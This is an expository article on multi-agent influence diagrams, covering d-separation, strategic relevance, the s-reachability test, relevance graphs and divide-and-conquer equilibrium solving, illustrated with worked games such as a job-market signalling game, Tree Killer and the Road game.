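# Strategic relevance and the relevance graph in multi-agent influence diagrams

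## Games drawn as influence diagrams

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several agents make choices and each agent's payoff may depend on what the others choose. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents a game as a network whose nodes stand for chance events, decisions and payoffs, and whose arrows show how these affect one another. Koller and Milch (2001) introduced MAIDs in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, mainly because older representations become unmanageably large when a game has many decisions. They also wanted to be able to tell from the network alone which decisions depend on which others.

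### Trees and networks

A game tree, or extensive form, is the usual way to draw a game that unfolds over time. It starts at a single point and branches at every chance event and decision, and each end point lists a payoff for each agent. If every path contains the same decisions, one more yes-or-no decision doubles the number of end points, so the tree grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

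Koller and Milch illustrate the problem with a road that advances from north to south through undeveloped land. Each of n agents owns a plot beside it. When the road reaches a plot, the owner chooses what to build, knowing some private facts about the land and seeing what stands on the two plots just north. The owner's payoff depends on those private facts and on the neighbouring buildings to the north, to the south and across the road. With three possible values for each private fact and three types of building, the tree has 3²ⁿ end points, or 6,561 for four plots and about 3.5 billion for ten. The size of the MAID grows in proportion to n. It has one chance node and one decision node per plot, plus the payoffs, and no decision has more than three arrows into it.

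The traditional forms have another problem besides their size. In their 2003 journal article of the same title, Koller and Milch object that these forms "obscure much of the structure of real-world games". To find out from a tree whether an event matters to an agent, a reader has to compare the payoffs at the end points one by one, whereas in a network the reader can tell from the absence of an arrow.

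Bayesian networks represent dependencies among uncertain events as arrows. Influence diagrams added the decisions and payoffs of a single decision-maker, and MAIDs allow more than one. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, list compactness first among three advantages over trees, but MAIDs are not always more compact. In some games, the choices available later depend heavily on earlier ones, as when one move ends play at once. A tree stops at that move, whereas a naive MAID keeps a node for every decision that might have followed. Koller and Milch concede that such a MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree.

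### The parts of a MAID

A MAID consists of a set of agents and a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads from a node back to itself. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node is a variable of one of three kinds, and what an arrow means depends on the kind of variable it enters.

Nature sets the value of a chance variable. The MAID specifies the variable's probability distribution for every combination of its parents' values, so an arrow into the variable means that this distribution may depend on the parent's value.

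A decision variable belongs to an agent, who picks its value from a list of options. The MAID assigns it no probabilities because how the agent will choose is still undetermined. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the parent variable before choosing. Agents can base their choices only on what they know, so the variables a choice may depend on are the same ones the agent observes. If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent must choose without knowing its value.

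A utility variable also belongs to an agent. Its value is a number fixed by the values of its parents, and no arrow leaves it. An agent's total utility is the sum of its utility variables.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as its running example. It is a signalling game, in which one agent's visible action may reveal something the other cannot see. A worker is hard-working with probability 1/2 and otherwise lazy. The worker knows which, and chooses whether to go to university. A firm then offers the worker a job or rejects the application, but its automated hiring system has access only to the worker's education.

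A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker and −2 for hiring a lazy one. It gets −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell below gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's.

| Worker | Job offer | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
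| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The diagram has five nodes: the worker's temperament T, the worker's decision D1, the firm's decision D2, the worker's payoff U1 and the firm's payoff U2. Seven arrows join them. Three run from T to D1, U1 and U2, because the worker knows T and both payoffs depend on it. Two run from D1, one to D2 because the firm sees the worker's education, and one to U1 because the worker bears the cost of university. The last two run from D2 to U1 and U2.

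No arrow runs from T to D2, because the firm cannot observe temperament. There is also no arrow from D1 to U2, because a degree in itself is worth nothing to the firm. In the table, the firm's payoffs in the first row therefore match those in the second, and those in the third row match those in the fourth.

As a tree, the same game has one branching point for nature, two for the worker, four for the firm and eight end points. To express the firm's ignorance, the tree also needs information sets, which group branching points that an agent cannot tell apart. The firm's four points fall into two sets, one for graduates and one for everybody else. Koller and Milch give a general method for turning a MAID into a tree. It puts two branching points for a decision into the same information set exactly when that decision's parents have the same values at both. They prove that each agent's expected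 payoff is the same in the tree as in the MAID, however the agents behave.

### Decision rules and equilibrium

A decision context is one combination of values of the variables that an agent observes at a decision. A decision rule gives a probability distribution over the options for each context. The worker's rule comes down to two numbers, the probability of going to university if hard-working and the probability if lazy. The firm's rule also needs two, the probability of hiring a graduate and that of hiring a non-graduate. A policy profile contains one decision rule for every decision of every agent, so here it amounts to four numbers. (Koller and Milch say "strategy profile".)

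A decision rule has exactly the same form as the distribution that a MAID attaches to a chance variable. Anyone who fixes the rule at a decision thereby turns the decision into a chance variable. To the worker, a firm that hires four non-graduates in five is no different from a lottery with the same odds. Fixing every rule leaves no decisions at all, and the MAID becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. The probability of any course of events is then a product with one factor per variable. If π1 and π2 are the rules of the worker and the firm,

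P(t, d1, d2) = P(t) · π1(d1 | t) · π2(d2 | d1).

An agent's expected utility under a policy profile is the average of its total payoff, weighted by these probabilities. Under the profile in which hard workers go to university, lazy ones do not, and the firm hires only graduates, a hard-working worker ends up with 4 and a lazy one with 0. Each type is equally likely, so the worker's expected utility is 2. The firm's, calculated the same way, is 1.5.

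That profile sorts workers perfectly, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own expected utility by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Here, a lazy worker who went to university would get the job and end up with 3 instead of 0.

Hammond and colleagues list the equilibria that the game does have:

- Nobody goes to university and the firm hires non-graduates. The worker's expected utility is 5. How the firm would treat a graduate makes no difference, since even a certain job would not repay the cost of the degree.
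- Everybody goes to university and the firm hires graduates. It hires non-graduates with a probability of at most 3/5, low enough that even a lazy worker prefers to pay for the degree. The worker expects 3.5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go with probability 1/2. The firm hires every graduate, and non-graduates with probability 4/5. The worker expects 4.

The last of these needs some checking. A non-graduate is hard-working with probability 1/3, so the firm's expected payoff is −1/3 whether it hires or rejects, and it is willing to randomise. A hard worker's expected payoff is 4 with or without a degree, while a lazy worker's is 4 without a degree and 3 with one.

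All this assumes that both agents know the diagram, the probabilities and the payoffs. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) keeps the same definitions of decision rule and equilibrium but covers agents who are unsure about parts of the game.

### Reading independence from the arrows

Because a MAID with fixed rules is a Bayesian network, the standard graphical test of independence applies to it. The test, d-separation, determines whether learning some variables makes two others independent, so that news of one would no longer change the odds of the other. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality*, sets it out in terms of paths. A path is an unbroken route along the arrows, in either direction. Wherever it passes through a node, it forms a chain (A → M → B), a fork (A ← M → B) or a collider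 (A → M ← B). A set of known variables blocks a path in either of two ways:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in the set; or
- the path contains a collider, and neither its middle node nor any descendant of that node (anything reachable from it along the arrows) is in the set.

The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them.

The job market has all three patterns. For the numbers, take the equilibrium in which half the hard workers go to university.

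In the chain T → D1 → D2, temperament affects education, and education affects hiring. Hard workers get a job with probability 0.9 and lazy ones with probability 0.8, so an observer who learns only that a worker was hired should raise the probability that the worker is hard-working from 1/2 to 9/17. If the observer already knows that the worker has no degree, learning of the hire doesn't change this probability, because the firm hires non-graduates with probability 4/5 whatever their temperament. Knowing D1 therefore blocks the chain. The other paths from T to D2 run through a collider at U1 or U2, and they stay blocked as long as nobody learns the payoffs.

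The path D1 ← T → U2 is a fork. A degree adds nothing to the firm's payoff, but it predicts that payoff because both depend on the worker's temperament. Among the workers the firm hires, every graduate is hard-working and brings in 3, while a non-graduate brings in −1/3 on average. Once an observer knows a hired worker's temperament, the degree gives no further information about the payoff.

Colliders work the other way round, because conditioning on a common effect makes its independent causes dependent. Pearl's example is a graduate school that admits students who have either high grades or special musical talent. Even if the two are unrelated in the general population, they will be negatively correlated among the school's students, because a student with poor grades was probably admitted for musical talent. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) describes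 this as one cause being "explained away" by the other.

In the job market, the firm's payoff is a common effect of temperament and hiring: T → U2 ← D2. For a worker without a degree, temperament and hiring are independent, as the chain showed, so the worker is hard-working with probability 1/3 whether or not the firm makes an offer. Suppose we then learn that the firm made a loss. Either it hired a lazy worker, which has probability 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15, or it rejected a hard-working one, which has probability 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. The probability that the worker is hard-working therefore drops to 1/9. If we also learn that the firm hired the worker, this probability falls to zero, and if we learn that it rejected the worker, it rises to one. The hiring decision now reveals temperament because only two combinations of temperament and hiring produce a loss, and they differ in both.

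The example uses a loss instead of the exact payoff because the firm's four possible payoffs are all different. Anyone who knew the exact figure would know both temperament and hiring, with nothing left to infer about one from the other. News of a loss gives less precise information about U2. One could add this news to the Bayesian network as a node with an arrow from U2, which is why the definition counts a collider's descendants as well as the collider itself.

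The exact-payoff case also shows that two variables can be independent even when the test does not find them d-separated. If a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are independent, given the set, in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If it does not, the theorem guarantees only that they are dependent in at least one such distribution. Pearl adds that they are dependent in almost all of them, since the probabilities must be precisely tuned to cancel the dependence. The job market's payoffs are an exception because both causes of a payoff can be worked out from a single figure.

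For games, the useful half of the theorem is the guarantee of independence. The test depends only on the arrows, not on the decision rules, so it can be applied without first finding an equilibrium. In the job market, D1 d-separates T from D2. Hammond and colleagues point out that a graduate with a job offer is therefore exactly as likely to be hard-working as any other graduate, whatever policies the worker and the firm adopt.

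## Strategic relevance and the test for it

The best rule at one decision often depends on the rules at others. For instance, a worker deciding whether to go to university needs to know how the firm treats graduates. Koller and Milch defined this kind of dependence between two decisions and found a way to detect it from the arrows of a MAID, without solving the game.

### When one decision relies on another

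The definition builds on what it means for a single rule to be optimal. A rule for a decision D is optimal for a policy profile if no other rule at D would give D's owner a higher expected utility when every other rule in the profile is held fixed. The fixed rules include those for the owner's other decisions.

In its simplest form, the definition has three conditions. D relies on another decision D' (equivalently, D' is strategically relevant to D) if there are two policy profiles and a rule for D such that:

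1. the rule is optimal for the first profile;
2. the two profiles differ only in the rule at D'; and
3. the rule is not optimal for the second profile.

In the job market example, two profiles that differ only in the firm's rule are enough to show that the worker's decision relies on the firm's. If the firm hires only graduates, a degree is worth getting whatever the worker's temperament, so always going to university is optimal. If the firm hires everybody, a degree only lowers the worker's utility, so always going to university is no longer optimal.

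Koller and Milch gave the definition in this form at a symposium in 2001, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) repeats it. If the definition is taken literally, however, an agent can count as relying on another agent's rule even when it has no use for that rule.

### Moves that are never made

Hammond and colleagues describe two autonomous taxis from different companies that stop, one after the other, outside two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. If the first is at the cheap hotel, the second should take the expensive one. If the first is at the expensive hotel, the second should take the cheap one, where it gets 3 instead of 2. The second taxi can therefore work out its best reply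 from what it sees, without knowing the first taxi's decision rule.

Yet all three conditions hold. In one profile, the first taxi always goes to the cheap hotel, and the second always goes to the expensive one, wherever the first has stopped. The second taxi's rule is optimal for this profile. Under this rule, the second taxi would make the mistake of joining the first at the expensive hotel, but the first taxi never goes there, so this does not lower the second taxi's payoff. If the first taxi's rule changes so that it always goes to the expensive hotel, the second taxi joins it there and gets 2 when it could have had 3. The second taxi's rule is then no longer optimal, although only the first taxi's rule has changed.

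An extra clause in the third condition removes the problem. It requires that D's original rule cannot be made optimal under the second profile by changing only its instructions for contexts that have probability zero under the first profile. The second taxi can keep its instruction for when the first is at the cheap hotel and replace the bad one with "go to the cheap hotel". The changed rule is optimal for both profiles, so the second taxi's decision does not rely on the first's.

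The clause works only if it uses the probabilities under the first profile. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* both print it with the probabilities under the second, and in that form it excludes nothing. For example, the first taxi is always at the expensive hotel under the second profile, so the second taxi would have to keep the bad instruction, could change only the harmless one, and would still get 2. In any game, two rules for D that agree in all the contexts that can occur under a profile give the same expected utility under that profile, so either both are optimal for it or neither is.

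Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, avoid the difficulty by considering only fully mixed profiles, in which every agent gives every option positive probability in every context. If two such profiles differ only at decisions that D does not rely on, the same rules for D are optimal for both. No rule in such a profile can make a context unreachable, so there are no unused instructions to repair.

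### A test on the arrows

There are infinitely many pairs of profiles, so nobody could check the definition by trying them all. Koller and Milch's graphical test, s-reachability, needs only the diagram. To test whether D' can be relevant to D:

1. Add a dummy variable M to the graph, with a single arrow from M into D'.
2. Treat D, and everything its owner observes before choosing there, as known.
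3. Look for an active path, meaning one that the known variables do not block, from M to a utility variable that belongs to D's owner and lies downstream of D.

If such a path exists, D' is s-reachable from D.

The reason this works lies in what D's owner has to calculate. Suppose the owner is in context pa and is considering option d. The part of its expected utility that the choice can affect is

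EU(d | pa) = Σ E[U | d, pa],

where the sum runs over the owner's utility variables downstream of D, and E[U | d, pa] is the average value of U given the option and the context. The owner can ignore its other utility variables because nothing it does at D will change them. The rule at D' therefore matters only if a change in that rule can change the probabilities behind one of these averages.

Research on Bayesian networks had already dealt with this problem. A variable is a requisite probability node for a question such as "how likely is this payoff, given d and pa?" if changing only that variable's own distribution can change the answer. A decision with a fixed rule is a chance variable, so Koller and Milch could ask whether D' is a requisite probability node for the payoffs that matter at D. They took the method for answering this, including the dummy variable M, from a 1990 paper by Geiger,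 Verma and Pearl. Each value of M stands for one possible distribution at D', so changing the rule at D' amounts to changing the value of M. D-separation then shows whether M can make a difference to the payoff once d and pa are known.

S-reachability need not be symmetric, even though d-separation is. The test for whether D relies on D' and the test for whether D' relies on D involve different known variables and different agents' payoffs, so D can rely on D' even if D' does not rely on D.

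A single search of the graph finds every decision that is s-reachable from a given decision D, in time proportional to the number of variables. Repeating the search for every decision takes time at most quadratic in the number of variables.

### What the test guarantees

Koller and Milch prove that s-reachability is sound and complete. Soundness means that if D' is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D', whatever the probabilities and payoffs in the game. In the formula above, if there is no active path, changing the rule at D' leaves every average in the sum unchanged, so the best options stay the same in every context that can occur under both profiles. The old rule may need to change in contexts that occur only under the second profile, which the zero-probability clause permits. Without that clause, the taxi game would be a counterexample, because the first taxi's decision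 is not s-reachable from the second's but the three simple conditions hold.

Completeness is a weaker guarantee. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) states that if D' is s-reachable from D, then some probabilities and payoffs for the same graph, together with some policy profile, make D' relevant to D. D' may still be irrelevant to D in the game at hand.

In the job market example, the worker's decision is s-reachable from the firm's, and with the original payoffs the firm's decision does rely on it. If hiring a lazy worker brought the firm 1 instead of −2, hiring would be better than rejecting for both types, by 3 to −1 for a hard worker and by 1 to 0 for a lazy one. The firm should then hire everybody, however workers choose their education, so its decision would no longer rely on theirs. The worker's decision would still be s-reachable, because the arrows would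 be the same. No test based only on the arrows could do better, since it would give the same result for both versions of the game.

### The relevance graph

Koller and Milch collect the results for all pairs of decisions in a relevance graph. Its nodes are the decisions of the MAID, and an arrow from D' to D means that D' is relevant to D. In practice, they use s-reachability to determine which arrows to draw. A missing arrow from D' to D therefore guarantees that D does not rely on D', while an arrow shows only that the structure of the game allows D to rely on D'.

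Papers differ on which way the arrows in a relevance graph point. In Koller and Milch's 2003 article and the 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues, they run from the relevant decision to the one that relies on it, as they do here. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same direction. In the 2001 papers and the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues, they run the other way. Milch and Koller explain that they reversed the arrows to make parents in a relevance graph more like parents in a Bayesian network, so a decision's parents are now the decisions on which its best rule depends. Hammond and colleagues returned to the older direction in 2021 because it made their account of subgames easier to present.

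### Five small games

Koller and Milch use five MAIDs to show what the test can distinguish. Each MAID has two agents with one decision each: agent a makes decision D, and agent b makes decision D'.

In the simplest case, b sees a's move D before choosing D', and there is no hidden information. To test whether b relies on a, we attach the dummy M to D. The path M → D → b's payoff is blocked because b knows D, so b does not rely on a. To test whether a relies on b, we attach the dummy to D'. The path M → D' → a's payoff is active because a has to choose before b does, so a relies on b. The relevance graph therefore has one arrow, from D' to D. The taxi game has this form: the first taxi should go to the cheap hotel if it knows that the second will always take the expensive one.

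In another of the games, b cannot see a's move, D, but sees a chance event that the move influences. Agent b's payoff depends on that event and not directly on D. Because b observes the event, it blocks the path M → D → chance event → b's payoff, so b does not need to know a's rule. Koller and Milch call b's information "perfect enough". Agent b has to know everything through which a's move could affect b's payoff, which need not include the move itself.

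The timing of moves does not by itself determine who relies on whom, as two games with simultaneous moves show. In the first, both payoffs depend on both moves. Each agent relies on the other, because each chooses without observing the other's move, through which the dummy's influence passes. The relevance graph therefore has arrows in both directions, forming a cycle. In the second, a's payoff does not depend on b's move, so the only arrow runs from D to D'. Agent b still has to anticipate a's move, but a can choose without considering b's.

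The remaining game is a simple card game. Agent a looks at a card and decides whether to bet. Agent b sees a's bet but not the card, and then decides whether to bet as well. Both payoffs depend on the card and on the two bets. Since b sees a's move, one might expect b to have no use for a's rule, as in the game with nothing hidden. But here there is another path:

M → D ← card → b's payoff.

D is a collider on this path, and b knows its value, which opens the path. The card is a fork, and b does not know it, so it does not block the path either. Agent b therefore relies on a. To interpret a's move, b has to know a's rule for betting, because a bet indicates a high card if a bets only on high cards but reveals nothing about the card if a bets on every card. Agent a also relies on b, because b's reply affects a's payoff and a cannot see it in advance. The relevance graph is therefore cyclic,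 even though b sees a's move before replying.

### The firm's problem in numbers

The job market has the same hidden path, M → D1 ← T → U2, where T is the worker's temperament. How the firm should interpret a degree therefore depends on the worker's rule.

Suppose only hard workers go to university. The firm should then hire only graduates, since hiring a hard worker yields 3 and rejecting one yields −1, while hiring a lazy worker yields −2 and rejecting one yields 0. If only lazy workers go to university, the firm should hire only non-graduates. The firm's best policy changes with the worker's, so the firm relies on the worker. Both contexts, degree and no degree, occur with positive probability under each profile, so the zero-probability clause makes no difference.

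If everybody goes to university, the firm learns nothing from a degree, and a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2. Hiring a graduate yields ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5 on average, and rejecting one yields ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0 = −0.5. So the firm should hire graduates, and any treatment of non-graduates is optimal because there are none.

If an applicant with a given education is hard-working with probability q, the firm's expected payoff is 5q − 2 from hiring and −q from rejecting, so hiring is better whenever q is above 1/3. The diagram and the payoffs determine this threshold, but the firm needs the worker's rule to work out whether q is above it for graduates and for non-graduates.

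As the earlier example showed, the worker also relies on the firm, so the relevance graph of the job market has arrows in both directions between D1 and D2.

### The Tree Killer game

A game with hidden information can have an acyclic relevance graph. In Koller and Milch's Tree Killer example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her if a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard did not block the view of the ocean. She first decides whether to poison the tree, which might make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor, who would reduce the chance that it dies over the winter. Before winter comes, Alice has to decide whether to build the patio. She knows whether the doctor came and remembers whether she used poison, but she cannot observe the tree's health directly.

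There are three decisions, and so six ordered pairs to test.

Bob cares about the tree and the doctor's fee. Alice's poison can affect the tree's survival only by making it sick, and Bob sees whether it is sick. His observation blocks the path from a dummy parent of the poisoning decision to his payoff, just as in the game where b's information was "perfect enough". The patio affects nothing Bob cares about. His decision therefore relies on neither of Alice's decisions.

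Alice's decision about the patio relies on Bob's, although she knows whether he called the doctor. The active path is

M → doctor ← tree sick → tree dies → Alice's view.

This follows the same pattern as the card game. If Bob calls a doctor only when the tree looks sick, Alice can infer from a visit that the tree is sick, and may infer from the absence of a visit that it is healthy. If he would call one in any case, she learns nothing from the visit about whether the tree was sick. The patio decision does not rely on the poisoning decision, however, because Alice remembers whether she used poison, and that choice did not depend on anything that is now hidden from her.

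When Alice decides whether to use poison, neither of the later decisions has been made. Bob's rule affects the chance that a poisoned tree will die, and Alice's own rule for the patio affects how much she would gain from the tree's death. Both dummies have active paths to the payoff she gets from the view, so the poisoning decision relies on both later decisions.

The relevance graph thus has three arrows and no cycle: from the doctor to the patio, from the doctor to the poison, and from the patio to the poison. Bob can choose his best rule without knowing either of Alice's. Given his rule, Alice can choose her rule for the patio. She chooses her rule for the poison last, given the other two, even though the poisoning comes first in time.

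The direction of the arrows is essential. La Mura's *Game Networks* (2000) had already introduced a graphical representation of games that captures independence in both probabilities and payoffs, and had used separations between parts of a game to simplify the search for equilibria. But Koller and Milch point out that La Mura's notion of strategic independence is undirected. Such a relation shows whether two decisions are linked, but not which relies on the other. In Tree Killer, each of the three pairs of decisions has an arrow in one direction. Without arrowheads, all three decisions would be linked to one another, and the graph would not show that Bob's can be considered alone.

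## Solving a game in parts

When the relevance graph has no cycle, as in Tree Killer, a solver can choose the rules one decision at a time. When it has a cycle, no order of single decisions allows this, so Koller and Milch order groups of decisions instead.

### Divide and conquer

A strongly connected component of the relevance graph is a maximal set of decisions in which each can be reached from every other by following arrows. A decision that lies on no cycle is a component by itself. No cycle can pass through two components, because it would join them into one. The components can therefore be ordered so that each relies only on those before it.

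Koller and Milch turn this into an algorithm:

1. Give every decision a provisional rule under which every option has positive probability in every context.
2. Find the components of the relevance graph and put them in order.
3. Take the first unsolved component and hold the rules at all other decisions fixed. Those decisions become chance variables, which leaves a smaller game.
4. Convert the smaller game into a tree, find a Nash equilibrium with a standard solver, and replace the component's provisional rules with the equilibrium ones.
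5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every component has its final rules.

When the algorithm reaches a component, every decision outside it that it relies on already has its final rule. Other outside decisions may still have provisional rules, but those rules cannot affect which rules are best within the component.

The provisional rules must give every option some probability. In the taxi game, for example, the algorithm solves the second taxi's decision first. If the first taxi's provisional rule never sent it to the expensive hotel, the solver could give the second taxi any instruction for that case, including the bad instruction to join the first taxi there.

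If the relevance graph has no cycle, each step optimises a single decision. The algorithm then closely resembles backward induction, the usual method for games in which everybody sees every move, but it also works for some games with hidden information, such as Tree Killer. Optimising a single decision never requires randomising. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, uses this fact to prove that every game with an acyclic relevance graph has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

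### Why the parts fit together

Each component is in equilibrium when the algorithm solves it. The result is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game only if solving later components does not disrupt the equilibria of earlier ones, and no agent can gain by changing its rules in several components at once.

The rules chosen in earlier steps stay optimal because later steps change only the rules for decisions on which the earlier components do not rely. By the definition of relevance, an optimal rule remains optimal when one of these rules is replaced. Koller and Milch extend this to any number of replacements by making them one at a time.

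To handle changes at several decisions, they assume perfect recall, meaning that an agent never forgets its moves and observations. In a MAID, each decision then has arrows from all of the same agent's earlier decisions and from everything the agent observed when making them. These known variables block every path from a dummy parent of an earlier decision, so an agent's later decisions never rely on its earlier ones.

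Suppose that no agent can gain by changing a single rule, and that one agent considers changing several. The agent can first restore the original rule at the latest decision it would change. That decision does not rely on the earlier decisions, where the remaining changes are, so the original rule is still optimal and restoring it does not lower the agent's expected utility. The agent can then restore the other rules in the same way, from latest to earliest. No step makes it worse off, so the combined change cannot have been an improvement. The same argument works for whole components if the agent restores them in the order in which the algorithm solved them.

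The argument needs only an order in which none of the agent's decisions relies on one before it. Such an order exists whenever the relevance graph over those decisions has no cycle. Milch and Koller call this weaker condition sufficient recall.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong without it. A film star chooses between two restaurants on each of two nights. He wants to avoid a robot on the first night and to choose the same restaurant both times, but on the second night he can't remember where he went. On both nights he knows which restaurant sponsors the winning youth baseball team, and the robot does not. Suppose he and the robot choose at random. The star gains nothing by going to the sponsor's restaurant on only one night, but if he goes there on both, his choices always match and the robot still can't predict them. His original rules were therefore not optimal together, even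 though each was optimal on its own.

### The Road experiment

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on their Road game, in which landowners build beside a new road. Owners rely on the owner across the road and the one directly to the south, because they cannot see what those two will build. They do not rely on the owners to the north, because they can see what those owners have built. Each component is therefore a pair of facing plots, however long the road is, and the algorithm works from south to north.

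With four plots and three possible values for every variable, the game tree is still small, but most solvers worked on the strategic form, a table with one entry for every combination of complete plans. A complete plan names one option for each context. The two northernmost owners know only a private fact about their land, so each has 3 contexts and 3³ plans. The other two also see two buildings, which gives each of them 27 contexts and 3²⁷ plans. The table therefore needs 3⁶⁰ entries, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸. (Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10²⁷, which does not match their own formula.)

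The largest game reported in the paper's 2001 AAAI symposium version has 34 plots and a tree with 3⁶⁸ end points. The algorithm solved it in about 1 hour and 21 minutes, using the game solver Gambit for the individual pairs. No measured time for a conventional solver is available for comparison, because conventional methods could not handle even small versions of the game.

The Road game suits the algorithm unusually well, because a longer road adds components without making any of them larger. If a game forms a single component, as the job market and the card game do, the algorithm saves no work, because it passes the entire game to the solver. Koller and Milch left open whether the structure inside a component could also save work.

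### Observations that an agent can ignore

Even a small component is hard to solve if its agents observe too much, because a decision rule needs an instruction for every context. Milch and Koller consider a Road game in which owners see all the buildings to the north instead of only the nearest two. An owner in row k then sees 2(k − 1) buildings and one private fact, which gives 3²ᵏ⁻¹ contexts, or 243 in the third row and more than 14 million in the eighth.

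An agent can ignore an observation at a decision if, whatever rules are used elsewhere, it has an optimal rule that does not depend on that observation. This can be detected from the graph using d-separation. But checking observations one at a time removes none of them in the extended Road game, because an owner has a reason to watch a distant building as long as the neighbour across the road might respond to that building.

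Milch and Koller's algorithm avoids this deadlock by starting with no observations and adding back only those that could help an agent. In the Road game, each owner keeps at most three observations (its private fact and the two plots just north) and so has at most 27 contexts. Milch and Koller prove that if every agent has sufficient recall, every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original.

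The converse does not hold, and the reduction can remove the equilibrium that every player likes best. In another example, a robot knows which of two restaurants has better food, but cares only about dining where a film star dines. The star wants the better food and sees where the robot goes before choosing. Both get what they want if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. A robot that expects the star to follow is equally happy at either restaurant, so its knowledge of the food counts as ignorable. Once the reduction removes that knowledge, the star can't learn anything about the food from the robot's choice, so this equilibrium is lost.

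### When an agent forgets its own move

So far, agents have used behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision. Under a mixed policy, an agent instead draws a complete plan at random before play begins and follows it throughout. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. It doesn't guarantee one in behavioural policies, but Hammond and colleagues point out that Koller and Milch's proof implies that every game with sufficient recall has one.

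If an agent has perfect recall, a behavioural policy can reproduce the results of any mixed policy. Sufficient recall does not ensure this. In Fox's example, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses whether to play a. It then chooses whether to play b, remembering its first choice but not the coin. Its mixed policy gives equal chances to two plans:

- play a only after heads, and play b only after a; or
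- always play a, and never play b.

After heads, the agent always plays a and follows it with b half the time. After tails, it plays a half the time and never follows it with b. No behavioural policy can do this, because an agent that has forgotten how the coin landed must play b with the same probability whenever it has played a.

A game without sufficient recall may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies. Fox shows this with a game adapted from earlier work by Wichardt. Agent 1 makes two yes-or-no decisions, A and B, and has forgotten the first when it makes the second. Agent 2 makes one yes-or-no decision, D, without seeing A or B. The game is zero-sum. If A and B differ, agent 1 loses 2. If they agree, agent 1 wins 1 when D matches them and loses 1 otherwise. A and B rely on each other, so agent 1 does not have sufficient recall.

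Agent 2 cannot play a fixed option in equilibrium. Agent 1 would match it at both A and B, and agent 2 would then want to switch. Agent 2 must therefore randomise, which it will do only if both options are equally good for it. Let p be the probability that agent 1 says yes at A, and q the probability that it says yes at B. For agent 2 to be indifferent, "yes, yes" must be as likely as "no, no":

pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), and so p + q = 1.

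Agent 1 can secure an expected payoff of at least 0 by always saying yes or always saying no, whichever does better against agent 2's rule. When "yes, yes" and "no, no" are equally likely, its wins and losses from them cancel out, so any chance that A and B differ would bring its payoff below 0. In an equilibrium, they would therefore have to be less likely to differ than to agree:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q < pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

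Substituting q = 1 − p gives p² + (1 − p)² < 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)² < 0. No square is negative, so there is no equilibrium in behavioural policies.

The game has an equilibrium in mixed policies. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin before play and uses the result for both A and B, while agent 2 chooses yes or no with equal probability. Agent 1's choices then always agree, and agent 2 cannot predict them.

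### Subgames and empty threats

Some Nash equilibria depend on a threat that an agent would not want to carry out. To exclude them, game theorists require that agents also behave optimally in each subgame, a part of the game that could stand alone. In a tree, a subgame consists of a branching point and everything after it, provided that this does not split an information set.

In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues introduced a counterpart for MAIDs. The later version of the definition, which calls them s-subgames, starts from a set of variables that satisfies two conditions:

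- If the set contains a decision D, it also contains every variable whose decision rule or probability distribution is s-reachable from D. (For a chance or utility variable, the test adds a dummy parent just as it does for a decision.) This makes it possible to solve the part without knowing the rules used elsewhere.
- If the set contains two variables, it also contains every variable on any directed path from one to the other. This keeps the part's probabilities consistent with those of the whole game.

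Fixing the values of the variables outside the set turns the set into an s-subgame, so one set can give several s-subgames. An s-subgame is feasible if some policy profile gives the fixed values positive probability. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible s-subgame. Every MAID with sufficient recall has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies, and solving the s-subgames from smallest to largest finds one.

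Hammond and colleagues illustrate the idea with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. Moving quickly breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees how robot one moves and decides whether to patrol. On patrol, it repairs any breakage but has a 1/2 chance of obstructing robot one, which then gets nothing. Otherwise, robot one gets 5 for a quick order or 2 for a slow one, minus 3 for a breakage. Robot two gets 6 if everything is in working order at the end, and loses 1 if it patrols. The table gives the expected payoffs, robot one's first.

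| Robot one | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Slow | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

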